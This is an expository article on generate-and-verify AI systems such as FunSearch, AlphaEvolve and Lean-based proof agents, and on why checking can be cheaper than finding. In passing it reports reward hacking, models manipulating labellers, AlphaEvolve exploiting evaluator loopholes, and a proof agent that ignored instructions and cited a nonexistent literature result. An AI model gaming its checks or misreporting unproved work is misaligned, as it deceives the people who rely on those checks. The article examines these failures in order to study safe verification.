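# Generate-and-verify systems as a way to harness machine creativity safely

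## Proposing candidates and checking them

A generate-and-verify system splits problem-solving between a generator, which proposes candidate solutions, and an evaluator, an automatic procedure that scores or judges them. The system keeps only the candidates that do well. In current systems the generator is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write prose, computer code and mathematics. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which evolve computer programs to improve their scores, work this way, as do systems that search for mathematical proofs a computer can check. The design interests AI safety researchers because people may have good reason to trust the check even when they cannot tell how a language model arrived at an idea or whether the model is reliable.

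### A small example

Suppose the task is to write 8,633 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. Someone working by hand could try dividing it by each prime in order. The first 23 primes, from 2 through 83, all fail before 89 divides it exactly, giving 97. Someone who is given the pair 89 and 97 can check it with one multiplication. Ninety times 97 is 8,730, and subtracting 97 gives 8,633.

A better generator finds the factors of 8,633 sooner. The square of 93 is 8,649, which exceeds 8,633 by 16, the square of 4. So 8,633 equals 93² − 4², which is (93 − 4) × (93 + 4), or 89 × 97. Pierre de Fermat described this shortcut in the seventeenth century, and here it replaces two dozen divisions with one subtraction. The multiplication that checks the answer is the same whether the pair comes from this method, a lucky guess or a language model.

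That multiplication is a verifier, an evaluator that returns yes or no on whether a candidate has a stated property. The exact statement of the property is the specification, and it is easy to write one that is too loose. If the specification requires only two whole numbers whose product is 8,633, then 1 and 8,633 pass. The verifier is still sound, meaning that it never accepts a candidate that lacks the specified property. But for someone who wanted factors other than 1 and 8,633, the result is a false positive, an accepted candidate that lacks the property they wanted. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 fixes this specification, but most are harder to fix.

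### The loop

Working systems repeat this exchange many times. A person writes the evaluator and supplies a starting candidate. The generator produces variants, the evaluator scores them, and the system stores the better ones and returns some to the generator to build on. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) built a version of FunSearch for working mathematicians, described in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*. It shows a language model two earlier programs, sorted by score, and asks for another. They expect the method to be most useful where the model's program may be "imprecise" because a rigorous evaluation function checks it.

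The search depends heavily on whether the evaluator returns a score or only a yes or no. *Without Miracles* (Cziko, 1995), a book on trial and selection as the source of knowledge, compares a thief guessing the code of a stolen bank card with the problem of finding the best amount of fertiliser for a crop. Each refusal rules out one of the thief's 10,000 possible codes but gives no information about which to try next. Crop yield rises and then falls as the amount of fertiliser grows, so each trial shows whether to use more or less. A score lets a search build on partial success, but it can only steer the search towards what it measures. Often that is a proxy, an easier measurement used in place of the quality people care about.

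Systems can also differ in how they use the verdict. In filtering, the system uses it only to choose among the generator's outputs, and the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change. In training on the verdict, the system uses it as a reward to adjust those weights, so the generator becomes better at producing candidates that pass.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

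Checking proposed factors of 8,633 instead of searching for them saves a few minutes of arithmetic, and the saving grows quickly with the size of the number. Trial division may have to continue up to the square root, so every two extra digits multiply the work by about ten, whereas doubling the number of digits makes school multiplication only about four times as long. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that the engineer did this by coordinating computing capacity, not by discovering a new algorithm. If the two factors have 135 digits each, checking them takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in a tiny fraction of a second.

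Theoretical computer science makes the idea precise with the class NP. A family of yes-or-no questions belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a fixed procedure can check in polynomial time, and if the procedure accepts no certificate when the answer is "no". The second condition is soundness again. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Factoring can be written as a yes-or-no question of this kind, such as whether 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 90. The answer is "yes", and 89 is the certificate.

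The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) explains that whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, is a major unsolved question. Membership in NP therefore guarantees only that solutions can be checked quickly. Most specialists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but this has not been proved.

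Factoring might turn out to be easy. America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a page tracking rumours of a breakthrough, recorded on 29 November 2026 that no lab had published a factoring algorithm. Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some internet cryptography. A fast factoring method would be serious news for cryptography, but multiplying 89 by 97 would still verify that factorisation. A generator is useful because solutions are hard to find, but the case for safety depends on checks that are correct and practical to run.

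Proofs can also be much harder to find than to check. In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced an eight-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, settling a question in number theory that had been open for decades. Ben Green of Oxford then cut the argument to five pages, which an expert could check in a few hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索* (2026). The Stanford number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the existence of such proofs as a strong hint that P and NP differ. The example illustrates the asymmetry very well, but it is weak evidence about P versus NP, which concerns how the required computation grows over infinitely many cases, because a single theorem is only one case.

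In open-ended search, a quick check can show that a candidate is valid and better than the last one, yet leave open whether it is the best. Ellenberg and colleagues illustrate their method with the task of building a large graph, a set of points joined by edges, that contains no closed circuit of four edges. A computer can quickly confirm that a given graph has no such circuit and count its edges, but there may be no short proof that no larger graph exists.

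### Older forms of the idea

In 1881, the French philosopher Paul Souriau wrote that an inventor knows the conditions the idea must meet, but not the series of thoughts that leads to it, and so has to begin at random. The American psychologist Donald Campbell developed this idea into a general theory in a 1960 article on "blind variation and selective retention". In a later formulation that Cziko quotes, Campbell's three essentials were a mechanism for introducing variation, a consistent selection process, and a mechanism for preserving or propagating the selected variations. These correspond closely to the generator, the evaluator and the store of kept results. Campbell added that generating and preserving variations conflict, so each must be compromised somewhat. Designers of search programs face the same compromise when they decide how many mediocre candidates to keep to maintain variety.

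"Blind" is easily misread as "random." Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell never required variations to be random and did not even cite Darwin. Simonton, for decades the theory's most active defender in psychology, admits that he added both the randomness and the link to Darwin, and that doing so drew much of the criticism. Campbell later tried "unjustified" instead, which fits a language model's proposals rather well. They draw on an enormous stock of human writing and are far from random, but they are unjustified until something tests them. When critics objected that real thinkers make informed guesses, Campbell replied that such guesses reflect knowledge someone has already gained, and that they narrow the search but do not by themselves explain how anyone gets beyond that knowledge.

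Gabora (2013) rejects the theory as an account of human creativity. When an artist makes a series of sketches, each sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches never compete under a common standard. This seems true of Gabora's example, Picasso at work on *Guernica*, but it applies less to a machine whose engineers fix the criteria before the search begins. By fixing them, the engineers give up an artist's chance to discover halfway through that the original aim was a poor one.

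By the late 1960s, computer scientists were building programs that worked the same way, which they called "generate and test". *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, by Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, describes a Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules. Its input was a chemical formula and a mass spectrum, the pattern of fragment masses produced when an instrument breaks up a sample. A structure generator listed possible molecules. A predictor, which the paper calls a rough model of a mass spectrometer, calculated the spectrum each would produce. An evaluation function then ranked the candidates by how closely their predicted spectra matched the real one.

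One test case was 3-octanone, whose formula, C₈H₁₆O, allows 698 chemically stable structures without rings. The program printed three, with the right one at the top. An earlier routine, rather than the final test, made this reduction. It checked the spectrum for signs of particular chemical groups and specified which ones the generator had to include or avoid. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that such rules of thumb are not guaranteed to keep the correct structure. If the rules exclude it, even a good evaluator cannot recover it, because the generator never proposes it.

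### What "creative" means

A candidate is creative, in the sense that matters for these systems, if its designers did not foresee it and it proves valuable. The definition takes no position on whether a machine has imagination or intentions. It is close to the one Simonton uses for people, which has a simple formula:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the initial probability that the thinker produces the idea, u is how useful the idea is, and v is how much the thinker already knew about that usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. Because the terms multiply, an obvious or useless idea scores zero. The last factor also explains why creativity needs a test, because by this definition a highly creative idea is one whose usefulness nobody knew beforehand.

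The standard example from machines is a move in the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, placed a stone on the fifth line in a position where convention allowed only the third or fourth. Players thought at first that the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and strong human players have since adopted the idea. David Silver of the DeepMind team describes the move in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour.

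Dharna and colleagues argue that the process behind such discoveries also produces exploits. Simonton's formula, applied to machines, shows why the two are hard to tell apart. An exploit can be as improbable and surprising as a discovery, and it differs only in u, the real usefulness. The evaluator measures the criteria its designers managed to write down instead of measuring u directly, so a candidate can score highly while being worthless or harmful. Getting a high score by exploiting the evaluator instead of doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

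### Four kinds of evaluator

How much room an evaluator leaves for such candidates depends on what it can get wrong.

An exact checker determines conclusively whether a candidate has the stated property, as multiplication does for proposed factors of 8,633. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are exact checkers. People or programs write proofs in them, and the software checks every step. A small part of the software, called the kernel, makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid. Errors can still come from a bug in the checker or a specification that states less than its author meant. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be reliable, including the hardware and the checking program.

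Finite tests try a candidate on a limited number of inputs. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who tested only the first forty values and concluded that the formula always gives a prime would be wrong, even though every test was correct. A computer program that passes all its tests can likewise fail on an input nobody tried.

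Simulators and numerical approximations replace a real test with a calculation, as DENDRAL's predictor did with the mass spectrometer. Their results are only as accurate as the model behind them. Search makes this problem worse, because a system that selects for high scores will collect candidates that the model scores too highly along with good ones.

Learned judges are models trained on examples to predict the verdict people would give, such as whether an answer is helpful. Nobody has written down the rule such a judge applies, so nobody can inspect the rule to find where it fails. We have least reason to trust the judge on candidates unlike its training examples, which creative candidates often are. Dharna and colleagues mention language models that manipulated labelling systems to make their own performance look better.

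Dharna and colleagues see the underlying problem as how to let AI systems make surprising discoveries without surprising and harmful results. A generate-and-verify system relies on the evaluator to do this, so the question is when a check can accept valuable unforeseen solutions while rejecting dangerous ones.

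## Evolving programs against a scoring function

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, short for searching in the function space, looks for a program that builds a solution rather than for the solution itself. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to improve on the best known answers to several open problems. Their main example, the cap set problem, shows clearly what each part of the system does because its rules are simple and its solutions are quick to check.

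### The cap set problem

Scientific American introduced the problem through the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features (the shape, colour, shading and number of its symbols), and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The most cards anyone can lay out without including a set is 20.

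Each card in the game can be written as four digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different cards form a set exactly when the digits in every position add up to a multiple of three. A cap set in dimension n is a collection of n-digit strings, or points, that contains no such triple. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to dimension 6. Dimension 8 has 6,561 points and a search space of around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ candidates, far too many to try.

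People using FunSearch usually write a fixed part of the program, called the skeleton. For cap sets, the skeleton starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a forbidden triple. The language model writes only the priority function, which gives each point a numerical priority.

Suppose the function gives every point the same priority, and ties go to the point that comes first in counting order. In dimension 2 the skeleton adds 00 and 01, rejects 02 because it would complete a triple, adds 10 and 11, and rejects everything else, which gives four points, the most possible. In dimension 3 the same function gives 8 points although 9 are possible, and in dimension 8 it gives 256. A better priority function puts the points in an order that lets the skeleton add more of them. Even a bad one produces a valid cap set, because the skeleton never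 adds a point that would complete a triple, so the generator can affect only the size of the set.

### How FunSearch runs

A run begins with an evaluator, a skeleton and a trivial priority function. FunSearch copies this starting program onto several islands, which are populations of programs that evolve separately. It then repeats these steps, with many copies of each running in parallel:

1. It picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
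2. It places both in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the first line of a new version with nothing in it.
3. The language model fills in the new version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs, such as several dimensions, and combines the results into a score.
5. FunSearch discards the program if it exceeds the time or memory limit or returns invalid output. Otherwise it stores the program on the same island.

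The draw in the first step decides how greedy the search is. FunSearch groups programs that earn identical scores on every input, and chooses group i with probability

P(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where s(i) is the group's score, the sum runs over all groups on the island, and T is a "temperature". If there are two groups whose scores differ by 1, the better group gets 73% of the draws at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. The temperature falls as an island fills up, then jumps back to its starting value, so greedy periods alternate with more exploratory ones.

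Every four hours, FunSearch also deletes all the programs on the worse half of the islands, judged by the best program on each. It restarts each of these islands with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. An island can get stuck when all its programs are variations on one mediocre idea, and the reset gives its share of the computing to a more promising line of programs.

FunSearch used Codey, a Google language model trained on code, and kept its weights fixed. The experiments used about a million samples from the model. In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, where the best known before had 496. A computer can easily check the set. Each of its 130,816 pairs has exactly one point that would complete a triple, and the computer confirms that none of those points is in the set. Finding the set was much harder, and only four of 140 runs succeeded. Ellenberg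 and colleagues later made 56 much smaller runs with seven different models and never got beyond 448 points, even though some of those models may have seen the record-breaking program in training.

Because the output was a program, people could learn from it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the winning priority function compared digits in mirrored positions, and used this to work out an explicit description of the set by hand. Reading the code also helped them with the cap set capacity, which is roughly the factor by which the largest cap set grows with each added dimension. FunSearch first raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then saw a symmetry in the code, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and reached 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap between the bounds remains.

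FunSearch also evolved rules for online bin packing, a practical problem in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, best fit exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, and one of FunSearch's rules exceeded it by 0.03%. The evolved rules tend to put an item in a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that are hard to fill.

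### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor. FunSearch rewrote one Python function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve edits whole files, hundreds of lines long and in any programming language, within blocks the user has marked for editing. It needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, and it benefits from stronger language models. FunSearch needed evaluations that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing per candidate, spread over many machines. To save time, users can set up a series of increasingly difficult tests, so that candidates that do badly on an early test are dropped before the harder ones.

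AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves results even when the user cares about only one score. They suggest that programs that excel on different scores have different structures, which gives the language model more varied examples to learn from. Users can also ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define, such as simplicity, but an evaluator that might otherwise be exact then depends partly on a model's judgment.

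The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. It did so by improving an optimisation program that searches for such methods. These programs normally give approximate answers, so the evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number to ensure the method was exact.

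*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of using AlphaEvolve. In one, called search mode, each program it evolves is itself a search method. The evaluator gives the program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, then scores it by the best construction it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Early programs tend to make large, rough improvements, and later ones make fine adjustments. The final construction can be studied, but the programs that led to it are often hard to interpret.

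In generalizer mode, a program has to produce a construction for any size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. This is harder, but it can reveal a general pattern. One such construction, for a problem about sets of points in finite grids, inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao, one of the four researchers. A computer-checked proof later confirmed another. But the pattern may hold only for the kinds of sizes the evaluator tries, as happened with a tiling problem scored only on perfect squares.

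### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported the failures along with the successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

In one success, AlphaEvolve took a few days to find 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, counting three equally spaced points on a line as a triangle. The previous record was 110. Earlier researchers had suspected that 112 was possible, because the best results for grids of side 16 and 32 were 28 and 56, but they failed to find such a set in many months of trying. Ellenberg and colleagues had used FunSearch on the same grid with a far smaller budget, and their best run reached 96.

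AlphaEvolve also made progress on the ring loading problem, which arises in routing traffic around a ring-shaped network. The goal is to find a constant that mathematicians had shown to lie between 1.1 and about 1.357. Any list of suitable number pairs gives a lower bound, which the evaluator calculates exactly by trying every way of choosing one option from each pair. AlphaEvolve found a list of 15 pairs, with 32,768 combinations to try, that raised the lower bound to 1.119. Georgiev and colleagues think a clever human-written program would eventually have found such a list, but AlphaEvolve cut the human work from weeks to hours.

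AlphaEvolve has failed in different ways. When packing squares into a larger square, it missed some known constructions. It also looked for 65 points in the plane with no eight forming a convex octagon, which would have beaten a decades-old record, but its best attempt contained exactly one such octagon. For a problem of Paul Erdős, it found only the known construction, perhaps because no better one exists. Other mathematicians then proved that the known construction is the best possible for all large enough cases.

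Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. They also found that it exploited loopholes in some of their evaluators.

### Use inside Google

Novikov and colleagues report four engineering results, each checked in a different way.

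| Task | Gain | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Simulation on past workloads, a test on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after the rollout |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini, Google's language model | 23% faster routine, 1% less training time | Timing on real chips, with half of the input sizes kept out of the search |
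| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits | Verification that the circuit still does the same job, and review by the chip's designers |
| FlashAttention, a routine used to run language models | 32% faster, with surrounding code 15% faster | Comparison with the original code on random inputs during the search, then confirmation by human experts for all possible inputs |

In the first two tasks, the engineers also limited what a bad program could do. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that Google's existing software has already found able to run the job. The matrix program chooses how to split a calculation into pieces but doesn't change the calculation. A poor candidate would waste time or capacity, but it would not produce a wrong matrix product or send a job to a machine that cannot run it. FunSearch's skeleton keeps a cap set valid in the same way.

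The other two changes could have introduced errors, so they needed stronger checks. Random inputs test only some cases and could have missed a fault in the FlashAttention code, which is why the experts' review mattered. The circuit result is the least impressive as an invention, since Google's later design tools found the same simplification independently. The scheduling rule has the longest record of use, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announcement reported that it had been in use for over a year.

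### Where the creativity lies

The evidence gives more credit to the language model and to the people who set up the problem than to the particular search strategy.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the model the "creative core" of FunSearch, but they believe it makes little use of the problem's context and mostly supplies varied, working programs with an occasional interesting idea. Their results did not depend much on which model they used. Ellenberg and colleagues likewise found little connection between a model's price and its results. The most expensive model they tried was the best on the isosceles problem, average on cap sets and among the worst on a problem in number theory.

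The choice of model seems to matter more on harder tasks. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with one that cost 15 to 30 times as much. On a fairly simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

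Selection clearly helps too. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier successes, AlphaEvolve did worse. It is much less clear that selection has to be elaborate. Outsiders could test this with open versions of the system. The developer Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement, and others followed. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

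Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 strategies built from components of OpenEvolve and another search system. They compared these with a simple baseline that always modifies the best program found so far, giving every strategy the same budget as the baseline. The tests covered four models and three mathematical problems, with more than 3.1 million model outputs. No strategy was reliably better than the baseline across the models and problems. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, note that the full OpenEvolve strategy, with its islands and its archive of varied programs, came last.

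Islands may still be useful, since this result comes from fairly small models (3 to 120 billion parameters) and three mathematical tasks. *AutoAssumption* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve had the highest average score after ten designs on a machine-learning engineering task, though it led the next system by only 79.7 to 79.3. Rankings also depend on how many runs each system gets. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies on a data-transfer task. The strategy with the worst expected score from a single run had the best expected score when only the top result of forty runs counted. Many published comparisons use one to three runs, so claims that one system beats another by a small margin deserve little weight.

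Farahbakhsh and colleagues go further and let the model run the search. Their coding agent decides which earlier attempts to revisit, runs its own experiments and submits candidates to an evaluator it cannot alter. The model therefore controls the strategy as well as the proposals, and the evaluator is the main part that people fix in advance. On eleven mathematical and engineering tasks, the agent matched or beat every earlier system that used the same model.

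People also contribute more than the word "autonomous" suggests. For the isosceles problem, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best sets probably had nearly fourfold symmetry and kept most of their points near the edge. In another case, AlphaEvolve had found only much weaker constructions until they told it that one of a certain size existed, after which it eventually reached that size. They report that expert users always got much better results than non-experts.

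People can also build a good deal of insight into the scoring function. In one problem, the goal is to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width so that they all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues measured how far each pair was from touching, because counting the pairs that touch gives no credit for near misses. This made the search go faster and further. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and scores that would lead the system to valid solutions.

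The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, are less inclined to speak of creativity. They regard the cap set result as refined brute force and point out that it settles only a simple kind of statement, an existence claim that a single example can prove. They are right about the kind of statement, since the 512-point set proves only that the maximum is at least 512. "Brute force" is harder to accept as a description of a method that sampled about a million programs in a space of 3¹⁶⁰⁰ candidates.

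### Davis's doubts

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised the most detailed early objections to AlphaEvolve. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he doubted that the results mattered much and complained that Google had published too little to judge them. He was impressed, though, by the range of problems whose solutions it had improved and by the drop from millions of samples to thousands.

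Several of the complaints now have answers. Google had described only the 13 or so mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, leaving out more than 37 others. The later study of 67 problems includes the failures. Davis objected that nobody outside Google could use the system, but OpenEvolve appeared before the comments were finished. In 2026, Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius announced that AlphaEvolve itself was generally available on Google Cloud. Davis also found no sign that AlphaEvolve had evolved anything but Python, but the chip circuit was written in Verilog, a hardware description language.

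How much human effort these systems require is only partly known. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours, which seems to conflict with the months reported in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. Both could be true if a first attempt is quick to set up and most of the work goes into revising the goal and the scoring function afterwards.

Davis questioned the significance of the matrix result because it uses complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the method could need between 50 and 144 multiplications instead of 48. The objection to this result is fair, but it applies to only three of the 14 matrix sizes for which AlphaEvolve improved the record. Davis also wondered how much mathematicians would care that 593 spheres, instead of 592, can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions,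 when the proven upper limit is 868. Some of AlphaEvolve's other constructions have been more fruitful, and two inspired separate papers by Tao.

Davis's remaining objection is that the method is narrow, and its designers largely agree. Novikov and colleagues excluded any task that needs manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve depends on automatic scoring. Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because, although a computer can check a finished proof, they were unsure how to score an unfinished one in enough detail to guide the search.

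## Searching for proofs that a computer can check

A single example proves that a cap set of 512 points exists. Most theorems, such as claims about every whole number, can't be proved this way, so the candidate has to be a proof. Later systems avoid FunSearch's scoring problem by using the information that a proof assistant returns before a proof is finished.

### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean looks like a short computer program. This one says that 8,633 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, and proves it:

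```lean
theorem factors : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8633 := by
  refine ⟨89, 97, ?_⟩
  decide
```

The first line is the statement. The symbol ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and Nat stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards. The two lines after "by" are tactics, instructions for building the proof. Lean keeps a list of goals, the claims that still need proof, and the only goal at first is the whole statement. The tactic `refine` supplies 89 and 97 and leaves a gap, written `?_`, for the rest. The goal is now that 1 < 89, 1 < 97 and 89 × 97 = 8,633. The tactic `decide` handles claims that a finite calculation can answer, so it does the arithmetic and no goals remain. If the proof had used 91 instead of 97, `decide` would have stopped with an error because 89 × 91 = 8,099.

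Tactics can be long, complicated programs, and nobody has to trust them. They produce a proof object, a full record of the argument in Lean's basic logical language, and the kernel checks that every step follows one of a small set of rules. For this theorem, the object contains 89, 97 and evidence for the three conditions. If a tactic has a bug and builds a faulty object, the kernel rejects it.

A proof object can be finite even when the theorem covers infinitely many cases. One example is the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n². It holds for n = 0. If it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1, because the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². The kernel checks these two steps and the rule of induction that combines them into a proof for every n.

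Lean also has a tactic called `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it. Authors use it to write a proof sketch, a file that compiles but still has gaps. A finished proof must not contain `sorry`.

### Why the source of a proof does not matter

Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends only on the statement and the proof object. If the kernel is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, whether it came from a professor, a language model or lucky guesses. But a kernel can have bugs, and one has made Lean's unsound in the past. The kernel also checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from what the author claims to have proved, as it does for some of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026.

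Mathematicians already relied on proof checkers before language models became good at proofs. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) reprints an interview in which Terence Tao describes a Lean project with more than 20 contributors. Each proved a small part of a larger theorem, and Tao did not have to check their work line by line. He said that contributors could be strangers and that "you don't need to trust them".

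Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, is less satisfied. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a prover trying to convince a sceptic who resists every step. Lean automates the sceptic's role. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority, because mathematicians come to understand a theorem by doubting it themselves. That is a good reason to keep reading proofs, but it doesn't weaken the case for using Lean's kernel to sort valid proofs from invalid ones, which requires only that the kernel sort them correctly.

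### Proposing, compiling and trying again

A language model can propose a proof one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean returns the remaining goals, so a program can search a tree of possible proofs and abandon unproductive branches. The model can also write a whole proof and have Lean compile it. If compilation fails, the message shows where the error is, and the model revises the file.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches a tree of possible proof steps. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the method. The system learns by practising on problems written in Lean, with a reward that depends on whether Lean accepts its proof, so it needs a huge supply of these problems. People had written far too few, so AlphaProof's designers automated the translation of ordinary mathematical problems into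 Lean, which gave them about 80 million, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). A translation that changes a problem's meaning can still be a useful exercise, because Lean can check a proof of whatever statement results.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof adds a second round of training, using that problem and a set of its variants instead of the general collection. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) equated the combined result with a silver medal.

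### Open problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions that nobody had answered, unlike Olympiad problems, which have known solutions. The agents start from a Lean file that contains the target theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Markers show which parts an agent may edit, and a final check confirms that the theorem statement has not changed.

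The basic agent runs Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model in a loop. The model edits the file, Lean compiles it, and the model uses any error message to choose its next edit. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, the model adds a note on what it learned, and the next session continues from there. Several copies can run side by side without sharing anything.

The full agent has two additions. It can send individual gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof shows that the current plan depends on something false. The full agent also evolves a population of proof sketches, much as AlphaEvolve evolves programs. This requires scores, and Lean doesn't score unfinished proofs, so a cheaper language model compares sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The ratings may often be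 wrong, but they affect only which sketches the agent works on next, so errors can waste computing time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on 353 open problems from the collection left by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

One of the nine shows why testing cases is no substitute for proof. Let A be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and let B be the numbers that do the same in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). Every number from 0 to 61 is the sum of a number from A and a number from B, but 62 is not, so a test that ended at 61 would be misleading. The largest member of A below 81 is 40 and the largest member of B below 64 is 21, and these add up to only 61. Similar gaps occur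 wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums always make up at least some fixed share, above zero, of the numbers up to N once N is large. The agent proved that they do not, because for some very large values of N the share gets as close to zero as anyone likes.

On problems it could not solve, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, or helper theorem, that restated the target in slightly different words. It did this even when told not to. In other cases it left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result from the literature, but the researchers found that no such result existed. A tired referee could miss either kind of gap in a proof written in ordinary prose, but in Lean the gap stays marked with `sorry` until someone fills it.

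### What the simple agent achieved

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the basic agent on the nine problems that the full agent had solved, and it solved them all. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems, but cost about twice as much as the basic one on most of the others. Similarly, elaborate versions of OpenEvolve did no better than a simple baseline. But the comparison covers only problems the full agent had already solved, so we can't tell from it which agent would solve more of the 353.

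The results depended heavily on the language model. The researchers also tried the basic agent with two smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof on its own, and none of these solved any of the nine. FunSearch's results had depended little on the model, because a priority function is only a few lines of code and a long search can find a good one by chance. A research-level proof needs many correct ideas that fit together.

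The figure of a few hundred dollars per solved problem excludes the money spent on the 344 problems the agent failed to solve. Nobody knew beforehand which nine the agent could solve, so the real cost of each solution was much higher.

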